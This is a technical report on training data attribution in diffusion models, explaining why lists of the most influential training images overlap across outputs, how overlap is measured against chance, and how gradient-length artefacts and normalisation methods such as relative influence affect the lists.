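# Why the most influential training images overlap across different generated images

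## How training images are credited for a generated image

Training data attribution estimates how much each training image contributed to one output of a model, which in this report is usually a generated image. An attribution method gives every training image an attribution score for that output, and the images with the highest scores count as its likely sources. Most recent work on generated images concerns diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator.

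When an attribution method lists the most influential training images for two different generated images, such as a truck and a frog, some of the same training images often appear on both lists. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, noticed this in classifiers, where the top-ranked training examples for different inputs "often have a big overlap". For diffusion models, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, found shared images with every method they tried. Most methods produced not much more overlap than randomly drawn lists would, but a couple produced far more.

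The overlap matters because researchers want to put these lists of influential training images to practical use. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) want to use them to debug models, detect leaks of private data and trace copyrighted material. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) have in mind artists who seek credit or payment. An image that appears on nearly every list is a poor explanation of any one output. A royalty scheme based on such lists would pay that image's creator repeatedly, perhaps for outputs the image did not influence. A company that deleted the listed images to stop one unwanted output might spoil other outputs or leave the unwanted one unchanged. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026)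 warn that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

### How a diffusion model trains and generates

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. In one training step, the training program picks an image x, picks a noise level at random, draws a field of random noise ε the size of the image, and mixes the two:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

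The number a depends only on the noise level, falling from nearly 1 when the noise is slight to nearly 0 when almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, plus a caption if the model works from text, and predicts ε. Its loss is the squared error, ‖ε − prediction‖². Models of this type typically have 1,000 noise levels, or timesteps. In a newer variant, EDM, the network predicts the clean image instead of the noise, and the loss multiplies the squared error by a weight that depends on the noise level.

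The loss on one image depends on every weight in the network. Its gradient is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise as that weight increased. Training averages the gradients of a small batch of images, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats with a new batch. Serrà and colleagues' models have between 100 and 146 million weights and went through 200,000 to 300,000 such updates. A training image can affect the finished model only through the gradients it contributed.

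Generation runs the noise process backwards. The program draws pure noise from a random seed, and the network removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. Different features of the picture become fixed at different steps. When Georgiev and colleagues followed a model generating a small picture of a horse, the chance that the final picture would be a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, where step numbers count down towards the finished image. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. The same model will generate exactly the same picture again if all the random numbers are saved and reused.

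### What it means for a training image to have influence

Most researchers now use a counterfactual definition of influence, in which a training image influenced an output to the extent that the model would have generated something else had the image been absent from training. A training image can therefore resemble an output without having influenced it. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer reproduce the output.

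Despite the randomness in training, two diffusion models trained independently on the same data generate nearly the same picture from the same starting noise, a property known as seed consistency. Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of the training images, retrained from scratch, and still got pictures strikingly similar to the originals. So if removing a chosen set of images changes the picture a lot, the change is probably due in part to which images were removed.

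The simplest numerical version is leave-one-out influence, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace back to early work on regression. Train one model on everything and another on everything except image i, then measure the loss of each on the output:

influence of i = loss of the model trained without i − loss of the full model

A positive number means the training image helped the model represent the output. Another option is to compare the two pictures the models generate from the same seed.

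In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) point out a problem with the seed-based version. Removing a training image could in principle change which seed produces which picture without changing how likely any picture is. The comparison would then show a large effect on this output.

Computing leave-one-out influence for a whole training set requires training one model on all the images and another with each image left out. For MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that many attribution studies use, that means training 118,288 models. Even this is too few, because training is random and the variation between runs easily hides the effect of a single image. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that halving the error takes about four times as many models.

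Single images may also be the wrong unit for assigning credit. If the training set contains fifty similar photographs of a red bus, removing one may not change the generated image, though removing all fifty may change it a great deal. In their follow-up, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford found that outputs become harder to attribute as the training set grows, and that some cannot be attributed to any single source. Searching over sets of images would account for groups like the bus photographs, but there are far too many possible sets to search, so the methods score images one at a time and sort them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this misses interactions within groups.

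Dai and Gifford found a way to get counterfactuals without retraining for each image. They trained 24 models on different parts of CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and generated pictures by averaging the models' predictions. They arranged the parts so that, for any one photograph, the models that hadn't trained on it had together trained on all the others. To remove a photograph's influence, they drop the models that trained on it and generate the picture again. This method increases the computation needed for training and generation 10- to 50-fold, and it can't be used on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

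### Three families of estimator

For an ordinary model, then, researchers estimate. Their methods differ mainly in what they use as a stand-in for retraining.

Gradient-based methods use the trained model to compute one gradient for the generated image and one for a training image. In the simplest case, the score is the inner product of the two gradients, which is high if the weight changes that reduce the loss on the training image also reduce it on the generated image. TracIn adds up these products over the course of training. Influence functions use only the final weights and correct for the curvature of the loss, giving the score g(generated image)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(training image), where g is a gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With 100 million weights, H would have 10¹⁶ entries, so TRAK first compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random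 projection. Zheng and colleagues adapted TRAK to diffusion models as D-TRAK and discovered by luck that it works better with the gradient of the size of the network's prediction than with the gradient of the loss, but they had no satisfactory theory of why. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. Two models can be equally far from the right answer while predicting quite different things, so comparing their losses can miss a real change. The paper's method, DAS, estimates the change in the prediction directly.

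Similarity-based methods use only the images themselves. A separate network, already trained on other data, turns each image into a vector, and a training image's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the generated image's. The usual networks are CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINO, which was trained on images without labels. These methods take very little compute, but they don't use the diffusion model, so they would return the same list for a given image whichever model had generated it. They can find influential training images only to the extent that those images resemble the output.

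Unlearning-based methods continue training the model so that it gets worse at producing a given output. They measure the loss on every training image before and after, and give the highest scores to the images whose loss rises most. This reverses the counterfactual of removing a training image and looking at the output. It takes far less computation, because each output needs one round of unlearning instead of one for every training image. However, it assumes that influence is roughly the same in both directions. Serrà and colleagues, whose method MUCS belongs to this family, say that the correlation is empirical and does not establish a causal relation.

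A gradient-based method such as DAS has to compute gradients for the whole training set at many noise levels, but it can store them and then process each new output in a fraction of a second. An unlearning-based method such as MUCS has to start again for each output. In tests by Serrà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MUCS took about 23 minutes per output.

### The top-k list and the retraining test

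Methods in every family give each training image one score for a given generated image. The k training images with the highest scores form the top-k list for that output. In experiments, k is often large. Wang and colleagues used lists of 500, 1,000 and 4,000 images, and Serrà and colleagues used 2% of the training set, or 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The retraining test checks such a list against the counterfactual definition. Wang and colleagues ran it in its most direct form: for each output and each method, they removed the listed images, trained a new model from scratch, and looked at whether it could still represent and regenerate the output. With 110 outputs and three list lengths, this comes to 330 trainings per method. Liu and colleagues, following Serrà and colleagues, use a cheaper version:

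1. Train a model on the full dataset and generate a set of outputs.
2. Score all training images for each output, and remove every image that is in the top 2% for at least one of them.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.
4. Generate again from the same starting noise and compare each new picture with the original.

As a control, they remove the same number of images at random. The result is an AUC, which here is the probability that an output changes more after removing the images the method picked than after removing the random ones. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The scores below, from Liu and colleagues, are averages over four measures of image similarity and six runs. TID is their own gradient-based method.

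| Method | Family | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO | similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | gradient | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | gradient | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | gradient | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

All of these lists contain some influential images. On MS COCO, choosing images by resemblance alone, using CLIP, does about as well as D-TRAK and DAS. The comparison is slightly biased in CLIP's favor because one of the four similarity measures is CLIP itself. CLIP's list scores 0.799 on that measure and 0.648 on a measure of visual structure.

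The test that needs less compute has a more serious drawback for studying why lists share images. It removes the images on every output's list at once, so the frog may change because an image that was only on the truck's list was removed. A good AUC shows that the removed images mattered to the outputs as a group, but not whether each image belonged on every list where it appeared.

### Two readings of a shared image

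A training image that appears on both the truck's list and the frog's may really have influenced both. All outputs come from the same weights, and the counterfactual definition allows one training image to affect many of them, which is called global influence. Dai and Gifford's ensemble estimates suggest that this happens, since some CelebA photographs recurred across the lists for different faces.

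The overlap may also be an artefact, meaning that the shared training image scores highly for reasons that have little to do with either output. This can happen when the score is an inner product, because a training image with a very long gradient can get a large score against almost any output. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a bias of this kind. The size of an image's gradient depends heavily on the noise level, and images trained at noise levels that produce large gradients came out as generally influential. Serrà and colleagues raise a similar suspicion about "hubs", points that are close neighbours of unusually many others.

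Retraining the model without the shared images would test whether their influence is real or the overlap is an artefact. If the influence is real, the outputs whose lists included those images should change more than they would after removing an equal number of random images. If the overlap is an artefact, both removals should change those outputs by about the same amount.

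## How overlap between lists is measured

Before retraining a model without the images that several lists share, a researcher has to find those images and show that there are more of them than chance would produce. Two random lists that each hold 2% of the training set will probably have some images in common. Researchers measure overlap in several ways, and the same lists can seem to overlap a lot or a little depending on the measure.

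### Averaging over pairs of outputs

Serrà and colleagues compare the lists two at a time. For m outputs and one attribution method, the procedure is:

1. Compute the top-k list for each output.
2. For each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of outputs, count the images that appear on both lists.
3. Divide each count by k, so that identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.
4. Average over all the pairs.

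Twenty outputs make 190 pairs. On CIFAR-10, where each list has 1,000 images, an average overlap of 5% means two lists typically share 50 images.

The chance level is easy to derive. Take two random lists of k images from a training set of n. Each image on one list has a probability of k/n of being on the other as well. There are k such images, so the expected number in common is k · k/n, and dividing by k gives:

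chance overlap = k/n

When each list holds 2% of the training set, chance overlap is 2%, regardless of the size of the training set or the number of outputs. The random lists that Serrà and colleagues used as a baseline overlapped by 2.0% on all three of their datasets.

The overlap between random lists stays very close to this value. Two random CIFAR-10 lists share 20 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, or 0.44 percentage points. Averaging over 190 pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 points, so a method whose lists overlap by even 2.5% on average isn't picking images at random. The uncertainty for a real method is larger, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 lists and one odd output affects 19 pairs. Error estimates should therefore resample whole outputs rather than pairs.

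Another common measure of similarity between sets, the Jaccard index, divides the number of images in common by the number of distinct images on the two lists together. For two lists of equal length with overlap o, this works out as:

Jaccard index = o / (2 − o)

An overlap of 50% is a Jaccard index of 33%, and an overlap of 2% is an index of 1%. At low values the index is about half the overlap, so anyone comparing figures from two papers needs to know which measure each paper used. For a single pair of lists, either measure can be calculated from the other. Averages over many pairs generally can't be converted this way, because the Jaccard index gives more weight to pairs with a lot in common.

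Neither measure accounts for near-duplicates. If the training set contains fifty similar photographs of a red bus, one list might include half of them and another list the other half. The overlap would be zero, although the photographs in the two lists are nearly the same.

### Counting distinct images

The other approach is to pool all the lists and count how many different training images they contain. *RelatIF* does this for classifiers, with the lists for 10,000 test inputs, and takes a larger count to mean that the listed examples are more specific to each input. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, describe a software toolkit for evaluating attribution methods that turns the count into a proportion:

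Top-K Cardinality = distinct images / (m · k)

The value is 1 if no image appears on more than one list, and 1/m if all the lists are identical. The toolkit treats higher values as better.

This definition makes no allowance for chance, and random lists do not score 1. A given training image is missing from one random list with probability 1 − k/n, and from all m of them with probability (1 − k/n)^m. The expected number of distinct images is therefore:

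n · (1 − (1 − k/n)^m)

With two or more random lists, the expected number of distinct images is always less than mk, because mk includes an image once for every list it appears in, and random lists can share images. Algebraically, (1 − p)^m is greater than 1 − mp whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the bracket is smaller than mk/n. Twenty CIFAR-10 lists of 1,000 have 20,000 entries, and the formula predicts 16,620 distinct images. When Liu and colleagues drew such lists at random, they got 16,636 on average.

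Unlike chance overlap, the chance level of Top-K Cardinality depends heavily on the number of outputs. For lists of 2% of the training set:

| Number of outputs | Chance overlap | Chance Top-K Cardinality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.05 |

A score of 0.4 would be poor with 20 outputs but about the same as random with 100. The same problem arises in interpreting the results of *RelatIF*. With five training images listed for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test inputs, the lists could contain up to 50,000 distinct images, but random lists would contain only about 31,600. The better of the paper's two proposed methods reached 26,550, which is 53% of the maximum but 84% of the number expected from random lists. Dividing the count by that expected number corrects the problem.

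The number of distinct images is also the number that the retraining test removes. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, 20 lists, each covering 2% of the training set, together contained between 21% and 33% of it, depending on the method and dataset. They describe their random control as equally sized, but the count they give for it is that of 20 random lists, which is larger than the count for any of the methods. If the control did remove more images, the test somewhat understated the effect of methods whose lists overlap a lot.

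### Two sets of lists with the same average

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, and a method produces a list of 200 of them for each of 20 outputs. These lists could overlap in at least two ways.

The outputs fall into four groups of five: trucks, frogs, ships and horses. All the outputs in a group have the same list, and no image is on more than one group's list. Of the 190 pairs of outputs, 40 are within a group and overlap completely, while the other 150 have no overlap. The average overlap is 40/190, or 21.1%.

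All 20 lists share a core of 42 images. The other 158 images on each list appear on no other list. Every pair of lists shares 42 of 200 images, so the average overlap is 21.0%.

These two patterns would need different explanations. The four groups might come from a method that finds suitable training images for trucks in general but can't distinguish one truck from another. With the shared core, the method credits the same 42 images with influencing everything the model generates.

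| Measure | Random lists | Four groups | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 2.0% | 21.1% | 21.0% |
| Average Jaccard index | 1.0% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Distinct images | 3,324 | 800 | 3,202 |
| Top-K Cardinality | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Most lists with the same image on them | usually 4 or 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Skewness of the counts | 1.5 | 3.1 | 12.7 |

The average overlap can't distinguish the four groups from the shared core because it depends only on the total number of shared images, summed over all pairs of outputs, and the two totals are nearly equal. An image on j lists is shared by j(j − 1)/2 pairs, so an image on five lists adds 10 to the total and an image on 20 lists adds 190. The four groups have 800 images on five lists each, for a total of 8,000, and the shared core has 42 images on 20 lists each, for a total of 7,980.

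The Jaccard index separates the two in this example, but partly by luck. With a core of 70 images instead of 42, its average would be back at 21.2%. Top-K Cardinality also separates them, but it makes the shared core look almost random. The 42 shared images take up 840 of the 4,000 places, and the other 3,160 places all go to different images, so the number of distinct images stays high. Top-K Cardinality could therefore easily miss training images that a method credits for every generated image.

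The most direct approach is to count how many lists each training image is on. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies the same kind of count for nearest neighbours. It defines the k-occurrence of a point as the number of times the point appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points. For random lists, the counts follow a binomial distribution with m trials and probability k/n. In the example, about 6,676 images would be on no list, 2,725 on one, 528 on two, 65 on three and six on four or more, so an image on all 20 lists would stand out.

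According to Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data*, the usual single-number measure for detecting hubs is the skewness of the counts. This is the average of the cubed differences between each count and the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing makes a few very large counts dominate, which is why the shared core scores so much higher than the four groups. Random lists already have a skewness of 1.5 here, because most images are on no list and counts can't be negative, so the right comparison is with 1.5 rather than zero.

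The average overlap can also be low even when a core of images appears on every list. In the CIFAR-10 setting, with 20 lists of 1,000 images, the average would rise only from 2.0% to 3.0% if ten images were on every list and the rest of each list were random. Those ten images would still be among the supposed sources of every output.

### Lists that depend on the output's class

An average right at the chance level doesn't prove that lists are random either. Imagine a method that looks only at the class of the output. For a truck it picks k training images at random from the trucks, and for a frog it picks k at random from the frogs. With C classes of equal size, each class has n/C training images, so two outputs of the same class have an expected overlap of k divided by n/C, or kC/n. Two outputs of different classes have none. If the outputs' classes are random, two outputs belong to the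 same class with probability 1/C, and the average overlap is:

(1/C) · (kC/n) = k/n

On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and lists of 1,000 images, the overlap would be 20% within a class and zero between classes. The average would be 2%, which equals the chance level.

Serrà and colleagues tested a method much like this one as a baseline. On ArtBench-10, it scored each training image by whether its class label matched the output's, and the average overlap was 1.9%. About 5,000 images tie for the top score, and the low average suggests that the program broke ties at random. If it had always taken the tied images in the same order, two outputs of the same class would have had identical lists, and the average overlap would have been about 10%.

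The average can even fall below chance when the method stays the same and only the choice of outputs changes. If someone generates exactly two outputs for each of ten classes, only 10 of the 190 pairs are within a class, so the average overlap is 1.05%.

### Scores with a part common to all outputs

Overlap between unlike outputs, such as a truck and a frog, needs another explanation. A simple model is to split each attribution score in two:

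score of image i for output j = cᵢ + dᵢⱼ

The common term cᵢ is the same for every output, while dᵢⱼ varies independently from one output to the next. Across the training images, the scores for any two outputs have a correlation equal to the common term's share of the variance. If cᵢ accounts for half of the variance in the scores, the correlation is 0.5.

Assume that both terms follow normal distributions. The expected overlap is then the probability that a training image is in the top 2% for one output, given that it is in the top 2% for another:

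| Correlation between two outputs' scores | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 42% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, two lists share less than half of their entries. Most of the overlaps Serrà and colleagues measured are between 2% and 7%. In this model, a common term that accounts for about a quarter of the variance would be enough to produce a 7% overlap.

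The model doesn't say where the common term comes from. Real global influence and an artefact of the method would produce the same lists.

It also leaves out a case that matters for gradient-based methods. In an inner product, the length of a training image's gradient multiplies the score, so a long gradient makes positive scores larger and negative scores more negative. Suppose one training image in twenty has a gradient three times as long as the others, and the rest of the score is independent for each output and normally distributed around zero. The correlation between two outputs' scores is then zero, but their top 2% lists still overlap by about 12%.

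### What to report

Papers that report the average overlap should also give its chance level, k/n, and the number of outputs. Those that count distinct images should also give the count expected for random lists.

Overlap needs to be measured at more than one list length, k. In the additive model with a correlation of 0.5, the expected overlap is 5.4% for lists of 0.1% of the training set, 17% for lists of 2%, and 32% for lists of 10%. Longer lists overlap more, but the ratio to chance falls from 54 to about 8 and then to 3. A researcher could make the same scores look more or less alarming by choosing k, or by choosing between the percentage and the ratio. Small values of k are also useful because overlap ignores the order of a list. With lists of 1,000, two outputs that share only their top ten images have the same overlap as two that share only ten images near the bottom.

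Overlap needs to be averaged separately for pairs of outputs from the same class and pairs from different classes. High overlap between two trucks is often reasonable, since a photograph of a truck may well have influenced both. Overlap between a truck and a frog is harder to justify. For caption-based models, which have no classes, researchers could group the outputs by how similar their captions are. Separate averages would immediately reveal the class-only method. They would also distinguish the four groups, which have 100% overlap within groups and none between them, from the shared core, which has 21% in both averages.

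The distribution of counts (how many images are on no list, on one, on two and so on) takes little space and is enough to calculate the average overlap, the number of distinct images and the skewness. It is best plotted against the binomial distribution for random lists. It also helps to identify the images with the highest counts, because these are the ones to remove in a retraining test.

### Whether low overlap means a better method

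According to quanda's project page, its metric assumes that attributions depend on the input and so should "vary heavily for different test points". Lower overlap therefore gives a higher score. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* also treats specificity as desirable, and reports an improvement of over 60% for its corrected method.

Counting distinct images is a reasonable way to catch one kind of failure, where a method returns the same list for every output, and it requires no retraining. The quanda toolkit's documentation, in *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, classifies overlap as a heuristic (a sanity check or desirable property), separate from comparisons with retrained models.

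Using the metric to rank methods is much harder to defend, because random lists do so well on it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, random lists contained more distinct images than any attribution method's lists on all three datasets, so random selection would have ranked first by Top-K Cardinality. The class-label baseline has a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, its overlap was at the chance level, but it scored only 0.566 in Serrà and colleagues' retraining test, while similarity search with CLIP had about three times the overlap and scored 0.660.

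The assumption also rules out in advance that some training images are globally influential. If such images exist, an accurate method would put them on many lists, and the metric would give it a worse score for that. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the lists are for. *RelatIF*, which introduced the count, prefers specific examples for explaining a prediction to a user, but accepts that someone debugging a model may want to see the same few troublesome examples repeatedly.

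Even when the lists are accurate, how much they should overlap depends on the generated images. Twenty pictures of the same red truck should share more training images than twenty unrelated pictures. No single target value could suit both cases, so overlap scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same generated images with lists of the same length.

Serrà and colleagues use overlap for a narrower purpose, to check whether a method does well in their retraining test only because it always lists the same structurally important images. Removing such images would damage the whole model and so change every output. They argue that the low overlaps they found rule out this explanation for the methods they tested. A low average excludes a large core of images common to all the lists, but to exclude a core of ten or twenty, they would also need to count how many lists each image appears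 in.

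## Large gradients that put one image on many lists

A gradient-based method can put the same few training images on nearly every list simply because those images have long gradients. The effect is easiest to see in influence functions, whose formula multiplies three factors:

influence of image i on an output = g(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(i)

The factor on the right, g(i), is the gradient of the loss on training image i. If training gave that image slightly more weight, the model's parameters would shift roughly opposite to g(i), because that reduces the loss on the image.

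H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying g(i) by the inverse of H converts the gradient into a change in the weights. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move would raise the loss on the other training images, and they move far in directions where the loss is flat.

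The factor on the left, g(output), converts this displacement into a change in the loss on the generated image. If there are n training images, removing image i should raise that loss by about the influence score divided by n.

The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the minimum. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, so researchers add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

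### Why length dominates

Let u(i) = H⁻¹g(i) be the displacement caused by image i. The score is then an ordinary inner product, equal to ‖g(output)‖ · ‖u(i)‖ · cos(angle between them). A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, which gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|score| ≤ ‖g(output)‖ · ‖u(i)‖

For a given output, ‖g(output)‖ is the same for every training image, so only ‖u(i)‖ and the cosine affect the ranking. The inequality limits the score of an image with a short u(i), however well it aligns with the output. An image whose u(i) is a hundred times as long exceeds that limit with a cosine of just over 0.01.

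A long gradient magnifies negative scores as well as positive ones, so an image whose gradient is long but points in a random direction would rank near the top for about half of the outputs and near the bottom for the rest. To reach almost every list, its gradient must also point slightly in the same direction as most outputs' gradients, or the method must ignore the sign. TID, the method of Liu and colleagues, squares the product at each noise level before averaging, so without normalisation a long gradient could raise the score for both groups of outputs.

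Take a model with only two weights, and let H be the identity matrix, so that u(i) is just the gradient. Output A has gradient (1, 0) and output B has gradient (0, 1). There are three training images:

| Training gradient | Length | Dot product with A | Dot product with B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (5, 5) | 7.07 | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Q = (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
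| R = (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

P is first on both lists by dot product. By cosine, Q is first for A and R is first for B, but P is second on both lists. The lists therefore overlap by half under either measure when k = 2. Cosine removes the advantage P gets from its large gradient by dividing by length, but P stays on both lists because its gradient still points partly towards both outputs.

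### Relative influence

*RelatIF* measured this overlap in classifiers and proposed a remedy. The images that influence functions ranked highest were often mislabelled or unusual examples that the model fitted badly. In a two-dimensional illustration from the paper, one outlier is the most influential training example for every test point in a large region, and only five other examples rank first elsewhere.

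An ordinary influence score estimates how much the test loss changes when one training image's weight in training changes by a fixed amount. The paper instead fixes how much the model may change, and looks for the training image that changes the test loss most within that limit. Its first version limits how far the weights may move, to a distance δ:

1. Changing image i's weight in training by ε moves the model by −ε · H⁻¹g(i) and changes the test loss by −ε times the influence of i.
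2. The limit on movement therefore means that |ε| can be at most δ / ‖H⁻¹g(i)‖.
3. The change in test loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest at this limit, where its size is δ · |influence of i| / ‖H⁻¹g(i)‖.
4. Since δ is the same for every training image, it can't affect the ranking and drops out.

The result is called θ-relative influence, after the usual symbol for a model's weights:

θ-relative influence = influence of i / ‖H⁻¹g(i)‖

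For a given test image, this gives the same ranking as the cosine between the test gradient and u(i).

The second version limits the change in the model's losses instead. It requires the expected squared change in loss to be at most δ², with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Here the Fisher information matrix F replaces H. F is the average of g(z)g(z)ᵀ over those same examples z, and the change in loss on any one of them is −ε · g(z)ᵀF⁻¹g(i). Squaring this and taking the average puts F between two copies of F⁻¹. F cancels one of them, leaving ε² · g(i)ᵀF⁻¹g(i), which is ε² times the image's influence on itself. So |ε| can be at most δ divided by the square root of that self-influence, and the score becomes:

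ℓ-relative influence = influence of i / √(influence of i on itself)

This is also a cosine, with F⁻¹ defining lengths and angles.

The paper compared the scores on a logistic regression for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of distinct training images on the lists for 10,000 test images. The last row gives the number expected from random lists, assuming the usual training set sizes of 60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

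| Score | MNIST, top 1 | MNIST, top 5 | CIFAR-10, top 1 | CIFAR-10, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 2,704 | 4,984 | 2,279 | 4,869 |
| θ-relative influence | 8,582 | 29,317 | 8,264 | 26,381 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 8,776 | 30,431 | 8,336 | 26,550 |
| Random lists (expected) | 9,200 | 33,900 | 9,100 | 31,600 |

With influence functions, each CIFAR-10 training image that appeared on any top-5 list was on an average of about ten lists. With relative influence, the average was about 1.9, not far above the 1.6 expected by chance. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label an average probability of 0.51 for images on the influence-function lists, and at least 0.91 for those on the relative-influence lists.

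Some of the paper's examples suggest that the new lists are also more relevant, which higher counts alone don't show. In one example, a model that classified surnames by language recognised the test name "Vasyukov" as Russian. For that name, influence functions listed Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as Nasikan and Bakai, while relative influence listed names such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

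### Whether the shared images had real influence

*RelatIF* used leave-one-out retraining on the MNIST logistic regression to see how the top-ranked images affected the model. For each of 100 test images, the experimenters removed the training image with the highest score and retrained with the same random seed. They also tried removing the test image's nearest neighbour.

| Image removed, chosen by | Change in test loss | Movement of the weights | Change in loss over the training set |
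|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes in loss.

The images picked by plain influence functions changed the test loss slightly more than those picked by relative influence, though the standard errors, at about 0.0025, are as large as the difference. The images picked by plain influence functions also changed the whole model about ten times more. So they did influence the test images they were listed for, but they influenced much else too. Similarly, for generated images, a training image could belong on both the truck's list and the frog's and still be a poor explanation of either.

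Part of the tenfold difference may come from the removed image itself, if the training-set total includes it, because the loss on a badly fitted image can rise sharply once training no longer includes it. The movement of the weights is not affected by this problem, and it also differs by a factor of ten. However, the paper also divides the change in test loss by the movement of the weights for each test image and then averages these ratios. Relative influence leads by much less on this measure, about 0.47 to 0.31, with standard errors of around 0.2.

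Logistic regression is also the easiest case for influence functions, because its loss is convex. The paper did not repeat the retraining on its CIFAR-10 network, so this experiment doesn't show that images shared between lists in a deep network have the same real influence.

### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) describe a different failure in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. While looking for training examples that an attacker had planted, they noticed that influential examples were missing from the lists because their gradients were too small.

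By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss has two factors:

gradient of the loss = (change in loss per change in the model's output) · (change in output per change in the weights)

The first factor shrinks as the model fits an example better. In a two-class classifier with logistic loss, its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The first factor is 0.01 for an image with p = 0.99 and 0.90 for one with p = 0.10. If the second factor is the same for both, the badly fitted image has a gradient 90 times as long.

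Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for single-output models and a broad class of loss functions, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor. With several classes, this is usually but not always true. For the squared error of a diffusion model, the first factor has length 2√loss, so an image that the network denoises badly tends to have a long gradient. The noise level also strongly affects the gradient's length.

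They demonstrated this with a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The model always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, whereas a model trained without the 150 zeros classified new ones almost at random, so those images clearly had a decisive influence as a group. Yet no standard gradient-based method consistently ranked them among the five most influential training images for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frogs first. The zeros were so alike and so easy to classify that the model soon fitted them almost perfectly, and their losses fell far below those of the photographs, often by several orders of magnitude.

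The same thing could happen to near-duplicates in an image generator's training set, such as the fifty photographs of a red bus. Training on each photograph makes the others easier to fit, so all fifty could have small gradients. A few unrelated images that are harder to fit could then replace them on the list of most influential images.

Hammoudeh and Lowd fix this by scaling every gradient in a method's formula to length 1, which they call renormalisation. The five most influential training images for a new zero were then consistently zeros. The best method was GAS, the renormalised form of TracInCP, which is a version of TracIn that uses saved copies of the model. GAS adds up the cosines between the training image's gradient and the new image's gradient at several points during training.

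Renormalisation also did well on ordinary data. Using five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked training images for a test image and retrained. Whatever fraction of the training set they removed, using the renormalised rankings raised the error rate on that test image at least as much as using the original ones. Plain influence functions had a slight lead in the MNIST test, but that test removed one image at a time. The low-loss penalty should do the most damage when whole groups are removed, which may explain the different results.

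### Different ways to divide by length

Renormalised influence functions divide by the length of g(i), while θ-relative influence divides by the length of H⁻¹g(i). The two lengths can differ a lot. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Two gradients of length 1, one in each direction, produce displacements H⁻¹g(i) of length 1 and 100. Dividing by the length of g(i) keeps this hundredfold difference, so an image whose gradient lies in a low-curvature direction could still appear on many lists. Dividing by the length of the displacement removes the difference, but requires a compute-intensive calculation with H for every training image.

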